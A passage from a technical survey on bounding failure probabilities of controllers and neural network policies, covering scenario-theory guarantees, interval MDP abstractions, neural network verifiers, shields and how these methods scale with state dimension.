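The 2021 bound by Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues for a drone in changing weather allowed a new flight strategy every day. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, instead look for a single policy that needs no knowledge of the day's conditions. They sample environments, maximise the policy's lowest success probability across them, and use scenario theory to bound the probability that a new environment violates the specification.

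Rickard and colleagues explain why it is too cautious to merge the sampled environments into one interval model, a simpler approach that uses the smallest and largest probability of each transition. Wind may push a drone left into one obstacle or right into another, but it is unlikely to do both. The merged model lets the adversary combine the worst transition probabilities from every environment in a single flight.

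Their method requires exact transition probabilities for each sampled environment. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, remove this requirement by learning each environment from trajectories:

1. Divide the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set, and train a policy on the training set by any method.
2. In each of the N verification environments, record trajectories and count how often each action in each state led to each successor. Turn the counts into an IMDP that contains the true model with probability at least 1−γ.
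3. Use robust value iteration to compute a lower bound on the policy's success probability in that environment.
4. Take the lowest of the N bounds as the guaranteed level, and bound the probability ε that a new environment falls below it.

If every lower bound were certain to be correct, the last step would be the ordinary test with no failures, which gives ε = 1.5% for 300 environments and 99% confidence. But with γ = 10⁻⁴, the probability that all 300 bounds are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 97%, which is less than the required 99%.

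Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let up to j of the lower bounds be wrong and count those environments as failures. With β for the overall confidence parameter, ε is the solution of

Σ_{i=0}^{j} C(N,i) εⁱ(1−ε)^{N−i} = β − Pr(more than j lower bounds are wrong).

The calculation replaces the last probability with its upper bound, a binomial tail with N trials and error probability γ. For j = 1, the equation gives 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.7% reported in the paper. Reducing γ would help more. With γ = 10⁻⁶ and j = 0, ε falls back to 1.5%, and the transition intervals widen only slightly.

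The experiments used 300 verification environments and up to a million trajectories in each. The table compares the guarantee with the lowest true success probability among the verification environments and shows how many of 1,000 new environments fell below the guarantee.

| Benchmark | Lowest true success probability | Guaranteed level | New environments below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone among obstacles | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.3% |
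| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.4% |

For the drone, the claim is that the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.71 in at least 97.3% of new environments. A single flight in a random new environment therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.69. The engineer can raise the guaranteed level of 0.71 by ignoring the lowest results, but this also raises ε. Ignoring the ten lowest raises ε to 7.5%, and 5.7% of new environments fell below the drone's new level.

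A tight guarantee does not imply a good policy. Schnitzer and colleagues also trained policies with a form of reinforcement learning that aims for good worst-case performance across environments. On the vehicle benchmark, the resulting policy had a worst-case success probability of 0.0002, which the method certified.

The method assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. If no trajectory includes a given action in a given state, each possible successor gets a probability interval from just above 0 to 1. This avoids the problem of unseen cells, but in a continuous system the engineer would have to determine separately which transitions are possible.

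The transition intervals are also not fully sound. Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson formula with a continuity correction, which relies on a normal approximation and can fail for rare transitions. Suppose an action has been tried H times and one successor has a true probability of 0.005/H. That successor has a 0.5% chance of occurring at least once, and even one occurrence puts the lower limit above the true value. This is far more than the error probability of about 10⁻⁹ permitted for each transition if γ is divided among the drone model's 86,912 transitions. Clopper–Pearson intervals would avoid this problem.

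Schnitzer and colleagues mention that, for a finished policy with a finite horizon, the engineer could also skip the transition model and count successes in each environment. After a million flights, the binomial lower limit at γ = 10⁻⁴ is within about 0.2 percentage points of the observed success rate. The guarantees in the table are 0.1 to 0.9 points below the true values. A transition model is more useful when the horizon is unlimited or the trajectories come from a different policy.

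## Verifying a trained neural network inside the finite model

Most abstraction methods compute their own policy by choosing, for each cell, the action with the best guaranteed outcome. An engineer verifying a network that is already trained cannot choose the actions this way. The network's output depends on the exact state, so it can vary within a cell. The engineer has to bound the outputs possible in each cell and build a finite model that allows for all of them.

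### Bounding the output over one cell

Suppose a system has one coordinate x, and its next value is x + u + w, where u is the network's output and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05. The network has two ReLU neurons, each of which computes ReLU(z) = max(z, 0):

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.05).

The output is −x between x = 0 and x = 0.05 and stays at −0.05 above that, so the network pushes the state back towards zero with limited force. Its output over the cell [0, 0.1] ranges from −0.05 to 0. For a network with thousands of neurons, a program has to find such a range.

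Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network one neuron at a time. Here the first neuron's value lies in [0, 0.1] and the second's in [0, 0.05], so u lies in [−0.1, 0.05]. This range is sound but three times as wide as the true one, because the method combines the first neuron's value at one end of the cell with the second's value at the other end.

Linear bound propagation avoids this by recording how each value depends on x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rule for a ReLU neuron whose input z ranges from a negative value ℓ to a positive value h:

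αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − ℓ)/(h − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

If z cannot change sign within the cell, the neuron is exactly linear there. In the example, the first neuron equals x, and the second lies between α(x − 0.05) and x/2. The output therefore satisfies

−x + α(x − 0.05) ≤ u ≤ −x/2.

With α = 1, the left side is −0.05 throughout the cell, so the method recovers the true range.

Combining this range with the dynamics can still lose precision. If the engineer knows only that x is in [0, 0.1] and u is in [−0.05, 0], the average next state x + u could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.1. But the network's output u is most negative where x is largest, and bounding x + u as a single function accounts for this. With α = 0, this gives 0 ≤ x + u ≤ x/2, so the average next state lies between 0 and 0.05. Li and colleagues describe a verifier that can treat the policy and the dynamics as one function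 in this way.

The table shows the interval for the probability of moving from the cell [0, 0.1] to the cell [0.1, 0.2], before and after the engineer splits the starting cell in half.

| Method | Whole cell | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.00003, 0.683] | [0.001, 0.157] | [0.001, 0.477] |
| Linear bounds on u | [0.001, 0.477] | [0.001, 0.157] | [0.023, 0.157] |
| Linear bounds on x + u | [0.023, 0.157] | 0.023 | [0.023, 0.157] |

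If [0.1, 0.2] is unsafe, the choice of method alone changes the upper bound on the failure probability for this step from 68% to 16%. After the split, neither neuron's input changes sign within either half, so the linear bounds are exact. In the left half, the network cancels x, so the interval shrinks to a single number.

Branch and bound automates the splitting. The verifier bounds the function over a region. If the bound decides whether the property holds there, the verifier is done with that region; otherwise it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. A common rule is to split along the coordinate with the largest product of the linear bound's slope and the region's width. Li and colleagues' verifier can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. It came first among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks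 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The number of regions can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

A verifier can also account for how likely each input is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe when its input follows a known distribution. These bounds apply to a single decision rather than a whole run.

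### Networks that choose from a list of actions

Many networks trained by reinforcement learning score a short list of actions, such as "push left" and "push right", and choose the one with the highest score. For such a network, the engineer needs to know which actions it chooses for at least one state in a cell.

Bacci and Parker introduced an early method in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They add a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks a given action and positive where it does not. The network always picks the action in a region if the upper bound on this output there is below zero, and never picks it if the lower bound is above zero. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the region.

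Bacci and Parker start from boxes of initial states and compute which boxes the system can reach at each later step, instead of laying a grid over the whole state space. Each piece of a box in which the network picks a single action becomes one option in a Markov decision process. Always choosing the worst option gives an upper bound on the failure probability from any state in the box.

The method was tested on a pendulum with two state variables and a cart-pole with four. The physics had no noise, but each action had a 20% chance of executing twice. The finite models had up to 225,000 states for the pendulum and 75,000 for the cart-pole, and the runs took roughly 50 and 30 minutes respectively. For some of the pendulum's initial states, the method proved that failure was impossible, but it covered only seven steps, or about 0.14 s at the standard cart-pole time step of 0.02 s.

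Some networks choose actions at random, with probabilities that the softmax function computes from the scores. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) bounds the scores over each region and converts them into ranges of probabilities. Suppose the score for braking lies between 1 and 2, and the score for coasting between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is lowest when the scores are 1 and 0.5, which gives e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5), or 62%. It is highest, at 88%, when they are 2 and 0. These ranges become transition intervals in an IMDP.

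The algorithm splits a region until no action's probability can vary within it by more than a chosen threshold. The table shows how the threshold and the regions' shape affected the bound on the crash probability in a cruise-control task, where a car had to avoid hitting the car ahead for seven steps. Octagonal regions also have diagonal edges, which follow the boundaries between actions more closely.

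| Threshold | Shape | States in model | Minutes | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rectangles | 8,395 | 64 | 17% |
| 0.5 | Octagons | 5,895 | 52 | 12% |
| 0.33 | Rectangles | 24,184 | 176 | 4.0% |
| 0.33 | Octagons | 16,899 | 152 | 3.1% |

Merging each new region into an earlier one that contains it saves time but can make the bound useless. For a bouncing ball over 20 steps, this shortcut raised the bound from 0.6% to 63% when the regions were rectangles. When they were octagons, the method proved that the ball could not fail, with or without the shortcut.

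### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues verified a larger system in 2021. Its networks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches, and replace a look-up table that takes a thousand times as much storage. Their inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. Each possible previous advisory has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. A run fails if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when that time reaches zero.

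For each cell c, a verifier finds the set A(c) of advisories that the network could give somewhere inside. The upper bound on the failure probability is

U(c) = max_{a ∈ A(c)} Σᵢ pᵢ · max U(c′),

where the inner maximum covers all the cells c′ that outcome i can reach. Each outcome is a combination of accelerations of the two aircraft with known probability pᵢ. The inner maximum is the same rule that set-valued models use. The outer maximum is needed because the network may give different advisories in different parts of the cell, and the model assumes the worst of them everywhere.

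The algorithm first splits cells in which more than one advisory is possible, down to a minimum size. It evaluates the network at the corners of each cell before calling the verifier. If the advisories at the corners differ, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only in the directions in which they differ. For the full system this took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

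These splits alone did not produce a useful bound, so Katz and colleagues added a second kind of split, for cells from which the same outcome could lead to cells with very different failure probabilities. They tested the combination on a simplified version of the problem in which the other aircraft descends at a fixed speed. The bounds apply 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

| Cells that the algorithm splits | Final number of cells | Seconds | Bound |
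|---|---|---|---|
| More than one possible advisory | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Also: next cells differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Also: next cells differ by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Also: advisories differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Once the algorithm had separated most of the advisories, uncertainty about the next cell mattered far more than uncertainty about the network. The extra splits in the last row target the remaining disagreement between advisories. They quadrupled the time and lowered the bound by only 12%.

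The full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. It guarantees a failure probability of at most 6.05% from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The bound is highest when both aircraft are descending steeply and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. It is 4.73% when both are in level flight and no advisory is active.

These figures are guarantees about the networks combined with a deliberately pessimistic model of the aircraft, not estimates of the risk in real flight. In the model, a pilot responds one second late and accelerates against an active advisory 20% of the time. The calculation was still useful early in the project, when it exposed an error in how the group had generated the network policy.

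### Upper and lower bounds with no time limit

An engineer cannot tell from an upper bound alone whether the network is unsafe or the model is too coarse. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) compute upper and lower bounds on the failure probability from the worst starting state, over an unlimited horizon.

Conditions such as x + y ≤ 1 define the cells. Two states belong to the same cell if they satisfy the same conditions. The algorithm tests whether the failure probability exceeds a target.

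1. Start with a single condition, which separates unsafe states from the rest. Build the finite model and compute its highest failure probability, which is an upper bound for the real system.
2. If this bound is above the target, collect the most likely paths to failure in the model until their combined probability exceeds the target.
3. Check whether the real system can follow each path, whether the network picks the required actions along it, and whether all the paths can begin at the same state.
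4. If every check succeeds, the combined probability is a lower bound for the real system, and the network misses the target. Otherwise, add conditions that separate the states responsible for the false alarm, and return to the first step.

Repeating this for different targets narrows the gap between the two bounds. In principle, the algorithm always finishes, because the state variables are integers within fixed limits and each round separates states that the previous model had merged. Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous states to future work, so their method does not yet apply to a system like the drone.

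The tests covered 32 combinations of tasks and networks. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving a sliding puzzle and delivering packages, and the networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. With a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, the algorithm narrowed the gap between its lower and upper bounds on the failure probability to 0.05 or less in 16 cases. In ten of these, it proved that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95. In another, a 64-neuron network for stacking four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the failure probability lies between 0.17 and 0.19.

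The lowest upper bound in any of the 32 cases was 0.19, so the tests do not show whether the method can certify a very safe policy. For package delivery, the lower bound was still 0.1 and the upper bound 1 when the algorithm ran out of time or memory. Vinzent and colleagues also ran five general-purpose model checkers, with the network encoded as part of the model. These did much worse, with one tool solving one case and every other run exceeding the time or memory limits.

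### Overriding the network with a shield

If the bound for a network is too high, the engineer can restrict what the network does with a shield. The shield, computed on the finite model, lists the permitted actions for each cell and replaces any action the network outputs that is not on the list. The engineer does not have to analyse the network, so it can be any size and can keep learning. The guarantee applies to the network and the shield together, not to the network alone.

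The shield has to be safe for every sequence of permitted actions, because the network may choose any of them. Suppose a fast action causes a failure with probability 1%, a slow action never does, and the limit for the whole run is 5%. Taking the fast action once and the slow one from then on meets the limit. If the engineer checked each action separately, assuming that only slow actions follow, the shield would permit the fast action at every step. A network that always picked the fast action would fail within 100 steps with probability 63%.

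In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) build a shield without knowing the equations of motion. They use recorded transitions to learn a model that predicts the next state, with an error bound that holds with a stated probability. The probability intervals in their IMDP account for this error, the noise, and where the state lies within its cell. They then remove actions until every policy restricted to the remaining ones keeps the violation probability below a chosen threshold over a run of unlimited length.

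The guarantee requires bounded noise, a finite list of actions and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be. Reed and Lahijanian point out that earlier shields built from data guarantee safety only in the estimated model, not the real system, and that shields requiring a failure probability of zero may leave no permitted action.

Marzari and colleagues observe that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems. Reed and Lahijanian go further, with tests that include a simulated spacecraft with six state variables. But a shield does not ensure that the system completes its task, and the shield's overrides may take the network to states that were rare in its training.

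### Replacing the network with a simpler policy

In distillation, the engineer trains a simpler policy to imitate the network, then verifies and deploys that policy instead. A decision tree that tests one variable at a time is convenient because each of its actions applies to a set of boxes, so the engineer doesn't need to compute bounds on a network. But the simpler policy may perform worse. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier study of aircraft collision avoidance in which decision trees performed worse than neural networks and needed much more storage.

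The guarantee covers the distilled policy, not the original network. If the engineer deploys the original network, its failure probability could exceed the distilled policy's by up to the probability that the two policies disagree at some point in a run.

Some methods also learn the finite model. They train an encoder that maps each observation to one of a finite number of states, estimate the transition probabilities from runs, and check the simple policy on the learned model. The guarantee then depends on how closely this model matches the real system. Suppose that, at the states the policy visits, the model assigns an average of 0.1% of the probability to the wrong next states. Over 100 steps, the failure probability computed on the model can differ from the real one by up to 10 percentage points. A computed probability of 1% therefore guarantees only that the real one is at most 11%.

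The engineer has to measure this mismatch at the states the deployed policy visits. Delgrange (2026) warns in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates of the mismatch are conservative and often assume that the data distribution never changes. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data include no forklifts there.

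Delgrange proposes updating the mismatch estimate as the robot learns and treating rarely visited routes as uncertified. For a finished policy, the engineer can instead measure the mismatch on fresh runs. However, counting the collisions in those same runs bounds the collision probability without the learned model.

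## What happens to the bounds as the state dimension grows

Most of the finite models described so far have two to four state variables, and the largest has six. A quadrotor has 12, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. A four-legged robot with three joints per leg has 36, because each joint adds an angle and a speed to the 12 variables of the body. With this many variables, most finite models no longer fit in any computer's memory, and intervals estimated from data become too wide to be useful. The test on independent runs still works, but its ε is then less informative about any particular starting state.

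### Cells and transitions

A grid over n state variables with r cells per axis has rⁿ cells. A flat IMDP stores a separate interval for each pair of cells, so it needs up to r²ⁿ intervals per action. The table gives the memory needed for r = 10 and one action, at 16 bytes per interval. The last column is for a model, described below, that stores each coordinate separately.

| State variables | Cells | Intervals | Memory, flat | Memory, by coordinate |
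|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10⁴ | 160 kB | 32 kB |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 16 TB | 1 GB |
| 12 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹³ TB | 1,900 TB |
| 36 | 10³⁶ | 10⁷² | 1.6 × 10⁶¹ TB | 5.8 × 10²⁷ TB |

Ten cells per axis is already coarse. In a room 10 m wide, it locates the quadrotor only to the nearest metre.

Leaving out impossible transitions saves memory, but not enough for the quadrotor. If the system can reach only three cells along each axis in one step, each cell has 3ⁿ successors instead of 10ⁿ. The six-variable model then shrinks to 12 GB, but the quadrotor model still takes 8.5 million TB. Even storing just one failure probability per cell would take 8 TB for the quadrotor.

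Samari and colleagues note that the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of control inputs. With five settings for each of the legged robot's 12 motors, a designer would have to compare 244 million actions in every cell. An engineer who verifies a finished network avoids this comparison because the network already determines the action.

Faster hardware lets these methods handle only a few more state variables. *DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool that builds finite models from recorded transitions, describes plans to run the tool on graphics processors to handle more variables and finer partitions. But one step of value iteration on a full model takes time proportional to r²ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and r is the number of intervals per variable. At r = 10, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only one or two more variables in the same time.

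### Confidence and interval width

When an engineer estimates the intervals from data, the union bound divides the total allowed error probability among all the interval limits. For an overall confidence of 95% with ten cells per axis and one action, each limit gets β = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in two dimensions, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in six and 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ in twelve. The number of samples needed per cell grows much more slowly than β shrinks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.01 takes about 65,000 samples per cell in two dimensions and 295,000 in twelve.

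The greater difficulty is that a margin of 0.01 is too wide to be useful when the probabilities themselves are tiny. Suppose the next state is equally likely to fall into any of three cells along each of the n axes, independently of the other axes. Each of the 3ⁿ possible successor cells then has probability 3⁻ⁿ. With 10,000 samples from one starting cell, the Clopper–Pearson intervals for a typical successor are as follows.

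| State variables | Successor cells | True probability of each | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.111 | [0.097, 0.126] |
| 6 | 729 | 0.0014 | [0.00007, 0.0065] |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.0000019 | [0, 0.0059] |

In two dimensions, if two of the nine cells are unsafe, the true failure probability for this step is 22% and the upper bound is 25%. In six dimensions, the lower limits add up to about 5%, so the adversary can distribute the other 95%. If a fifth of the cells are unsafe, the bound exceeds 90%. In twelve dimensions, 98% of the successor cells receive no sample. The bound reaches 100% if 171 of them are unsafe, although their true total probability is 0.03%.

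Intervals also widen when the noise distribution is known exactly. Suppose the probability that one coordinate lands in its target range varies between 0.30 and 0.40, depending on where the state lies in the starting cell. If every coordinate behaves this way, the probability of landing in the target cell varies by a factor of (0.40/0.30)ⁿ in n dimensions, which is 1.8 for n = 2, 32 for n = 12 and about 31,000 for n = 36.

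In heating tests by Gracia and Lahijanian, the complete bound loosened as rooms were added. With interval models, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.031 for two rooms, 0.066 for three and 0.150 for four. Set-valued models reduced the gap to 0.013, 0.015 and 0.021, but they needed 17, 65 and 257 noise regions. Their memory use rose from 0.004 GB for three rooms to 0.544 GB for four. At that rate, six rooms would take about 10 TB.

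### Extending a sampled check to every state

A certificate avoids the grid, but an engineer who checks it only at sampled states must still account for the states in between. If the certificate's inequality is g(x) ≤ 0 and g changes by at most L per unit of distance, then a sample where g is at most −η guarantees the inequality everywhere within η/L of that sample. Covering every state this way takes on the order of (L/η)ⁿ samples, where n is the state dimension.

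*Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) combines this idea with the scenario theorem. Suppose every state variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If g were positive at even one state, it would exceed −η throughout a surrounding region with a volume of at least (η/L)ⁿ. So if the scenario theorem shows that g exceeds −η on a smaller share of the state space than this, the original inequality holds everywhere. The paper therefore sets the permitted share to a power whose exponent grows with n.

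For η = 0.5 and L = 5, the permitted share is 0.1ⁿ. The table shows how many random states the scenario theorem then requires for a quadratic certificate at β = 10⁻⁶.

| State variables | Permitted share | Coefficients | Sampled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | 3 | 1,900 |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 21 | 5.1 × 10⁷ |
| 12 | 10⁻¹² | 78 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 36 | 10⁻³⁶ | 666 | 8 × 10³⁸ |

At a million states per second, the quadrotor's samples would take about four years. This estimate is optimistic because L usually grows with the dimension too. If every coordinate contributes equally to the slope, going from two variables to twelve makes L six times as large and multiplies the number of samples by another two billion. The method also needs repeated noise samples to estimate the certificate's expected next value.

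Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, likewise replace infinitely many constraints with sampled ones. Their guarantee applies only above a stated number of samples, but it gives a bound for every permitted initial state. Kong and colleagues computed sampled certificates without a Lipschitz constant for systems with up to ten variables, but these certificates left a region where a run might fail.

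### Sampling whole runs

The number of independent runs the test needs does not grow with the state dimension. At β = 10⁻⁶, 1,375 runs without a failure give a bound of ε = 1% for both the two-variable system and the legged robot.

A set with 1% of the probability can extend across most of each axis in a high-dimensional state space. Suppose the test draws initial states uniformly from a box. A smaller box with the same proportions and 1% of the volume spans 10% of each axis in two dimensions, 46% in six, 68% in twelve and 88% in thirty-six. The policy could fail every time it starts in the smaller box without violating a 1% bound on the failure probability.

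Testing each cell separately would give more local information, but it would take rⁿ tests, and each would still measure only an average over its cell. Uniform sampling is also a poor choice for a legged robot, since most random combinations of joint angles and speeds never occur when it walks. The engineer has to sample realistic starting states, and the bound then holds only for that distribution and the tested horizon.

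### Storing one coordinate at a time

If the noise acts independently on each coordinate, the probability of landing in a cell is a product of n factors, one per axis. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, store only the intervals for these factors. Each pair of starting cell and action then needs r intervals per axis, or nr in total, instead of one for each of the rⁿ destination cells. This reduces storage per action from 2r²ⁿ numbers to 2n·rⁿ⁺¹, the formula used for the last column of the memory table.

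The bounds also become tighter, because the adversary must respect the independence. Suppose each of two coordinates moves left with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and right otherwise. The run fails if both move the same way. A flat model multiplies the limits, so each of the four outcomes has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. The adversary can give the two safe outcomes 0.16 each, which leaves a failure probability of 0.68. With independent coordinates, the true maximum is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

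Finding this maximum is hard in general, so Mathiesen and colleagues optimise one coordinate at a time. The adversary may choose the second coordinate's probabilities after seeing how the first one moved, which gives a bound of 0.60 in the example. This bound is sound but looser than the true maximum, and they prove that it is never looser than the bound from multiplying the limits.

The method was tested on linear systems with six and seven variables and no control input, using eight cells per axis. The six-variable model took 237 MB and the seven-variable model took 2.3 GB, whereas flat models would have needed about 1.1 TB and 70.4 TB. The guaranteed probability of staying safe, averaged over the cells, was 95.8% for six variables and 95.2% for seven. For a four-variable cart-pole whose dynamics were a neural network, however, the average guarantee was only 0.4%, even with 192,000 cells.

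Computing time is the next limit, because each update still has to go through every destination cell. Computing the bounds took six minutes for six variables and almost four hours for seven, about 39 times as long. If each further variable multiplied the time by the same factor, computing the bounds for the quadrotor would take about 38,000 years.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* estimates each factor from recorded transitions when the system's equations and noise distribution are unknown. This divides β among far fewer intervals and avoids having to estimate the tiny probabilities in the earlier example. With 10,000 samples in twelve dimensions, each factor of 1/3 gets an interval of about [0.30, 0.37]. The upper limit on a single cell's probability is then less than four times the true value, compared with about 3,100 times in the flat model.

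In the paper's largest test, a robot with four state variables had to reach a goal in the plane. The grid had 30 cells per axis, or 810,000 in total, and there were nine actions. Storing the factors separately reduced the model to 3.4 GB, compared with 80 GB for a flat one, but every cell still needed data. The guaranteed success probability was 50% with 1,000 recorded transitions for each pair of cell and action, and 87% with 25,000. Recording 25,000 per pair takes 180 billion transitions in total, which is practical only in a simulator.

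Both methods assume that the noise is independent across coordinates, and the data-driven method also needs known Lipschitz constants. A gust that pushes a quadrotor sideways and tilts it at the same time violates the independence assumption. If the noise is a mixture of Gaussians, each with independent coordinates, Mathiesen and colleagues can build one set of factors for each Gaussian and combine them. Such mixtures can approximate correlated noise, but the engineer then has to account for the approximation error.

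### Fewer cells and smaller systems

A partition can be fitted to the dynamics instead of being a uniform grid. In *Data driven finite abstractions by simulation relations with probabilistic guarantees*, D'Innocenzo, Rehman and Lun (2025) build one from recorded trajectories with a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the state space where doing so most improves the prediction of the next state. In each cell, they fit a linear formula plus a constant and record its largest error. The model then includes a transition to every cell where the next state could fall if the formula's prediction is off by at most this error. On a benchmark for systems that switch between modes, this partition needed far fewer cells than a uniform grid.

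The method covers systems without noise, and its ε bounds the probability that a new trajectory makes a transition missing from the model. For 12 variables, the formula and its error limit have 157 parameters, so the convex scenario theorem requires about 22,000 samples in each cell for ε = 1% at β = 10⁻⁶. The stated confidence is too high because the proof treats the cells as fixed in advance, although the same data determined them, and does not add up the cells' error probabilities. Determining the cells from separate data and dividing β among them would solve both problems.

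Another way to save cells is to replace the system with a reduced-order model, which has fewer state variables but behaves similarly. Reducing the quadrotor from 12 variables to four would cut the grid from 10¹² cells to 10,000. Samari and colleagues point out that, for a system with noise, the two models stay close only with a certain probability. Suppose that, with probability 99%, their positions differ by at most 0.2 m throughout a run. The engineer can then enlarge every obstacle by 0.2 m, compute the failure probability of the small model, and add 1%. This is useful only if the obstacles are far enough apart to leave room for the margin.

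Compositional methods divide a large system into parts, analyse each one and combine the results. If the legged robot's 36 variables could be divided into 18 pairs, the grids would have 1,800 cells in total instead of 10³⁶. But the analysis of each part has to allow for the influence of the others. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) constructs a certificate for each part from noisy data and combines them under a small-gain condition, which roughly requires a disturbance to shrink as it passes around any loop of connected parts. Rooms that exchange a little heat are likely to satisfy this condition, but a robot's legs may not, because they all push against the same body and a disturbance in one can strongly affect the others.

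### Controllers that act on camera images

A controller with a camera may have a small state but a very large input. A steering system might need only two state variables, the distance from the centre of the lane and the heading, while its network receives thousands of pixels. The engineer also needs a model of which images the camera could produce in each state.

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to generate these images from the vehicle's state and ten other numbers representing variations such as lighting and road texture. For each sampled initial state, a verifier bounds the set of states the vehicle could reach within K steps, whatever values the ten numbers take at each step. The method is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst case over visual conditions but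 only samples the initial states.

The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality converts the share of sampled starts that the verifier proves safe into a lower bound on the probability that a new start stays safe for K steps. With the 2,000 starts that Ma and colleagues used and β = 0.01, this bound is at most 96.4%, even if the verifier proves every start safe. The binomial bound would give 99.8% for the same result.

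The guarantee assumes that, for every state and every visual condition, the real image differs from some generated image by at most a fixed amount. The verifier allows for differences up to this amount, so the guarantee still holds if the generator misses some conditions slightly. But a finite set of photographs cannot establish that the assumption holds for every image. Sun glare or a wet road could produce an image far from anything the generator can create, and the guarantee does not account for the probability of that.

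Ma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a small physical car. They trained the generator for each simulator on 20,000 images labelled with the vehicle's state, then adapted the car's generator to the physical track with 400 more. Their training method gave a much higher guaranteed probability than three earlier methods. However, the images were greyscale and only 8 × 16 pixels, and Ma and colleagues list the low resolution and the small number of visual variables as limitations.

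In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues run the vision network on labelled images and count how often it gives each estimate in each true state. These frequencies replace the camera and the network in a finite Markov chain, so the size of the model doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

One method builds a separate Markov chain for each visual condition, because a perception network's accuracy can vary greatly between conditions. A network used for aircraft taxiing estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For each condition, the method computes the probability of failure from every state and the distribution of states after a fixed number of steps. It can then combine these results for any sequence of bright and dark periods without reanalysing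 the whole sequence.

The chain draws each estimate independently of the previous one, although consecutive camera frames are often nearly identical. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five wrong estimates in a row. At an error rate of 9%, the probability that five given estimates are all wrong is 0.0006% if errors are independent, but 9% if the five are always right or wrong together. The frequencies also come from a finite set of images, so a bound with a stated confidence would need confidence intervals around them.

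### The largest systems reported

The table compares the largest systems in the studies covered so far for which each kind of method produced a bound.

| Method | State variables | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model around a trained network (Katz and colleagues) | 4 | Uneven cells and a short list of actions |
| Set-valued model (Gracia and Lahijanian) | 4 | Known noise and a fixed look-up table as controller |
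| Factored model from data (*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*) | 4 | Independent noise and known Lipschitz constants |
| Certificate checked in every cell (Kong and colleagues) | 5 | Known equations and adaptive cells |
| Flat model from noise samples (Badings and colleagues) | 6 | Linear equations and strong actuators |
| Factored model with known noise (Mathiesen and colleagues) | 7 | Linear equations, independent noise and no control input |
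| Certificate checked at samples (Kong and colleagues) | 10 | No guarantee in a small unknown region |
| Independent runs (Dietrich and colleagues) | 12 | A bound only for starts drawn at random |

The largest system in the table with a bound on the failure probability from every starting state has seven variables and is linear. The two entries with ten or more variables leave some states without a guarantee. For the quadrotor, an engineer can therefore bound the average failure probability over a distribution of starting states with a few thousand simulated flights, but none of the grid methods in the table could give a bound for each starting state.

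## Checking the assumptions behind a bound

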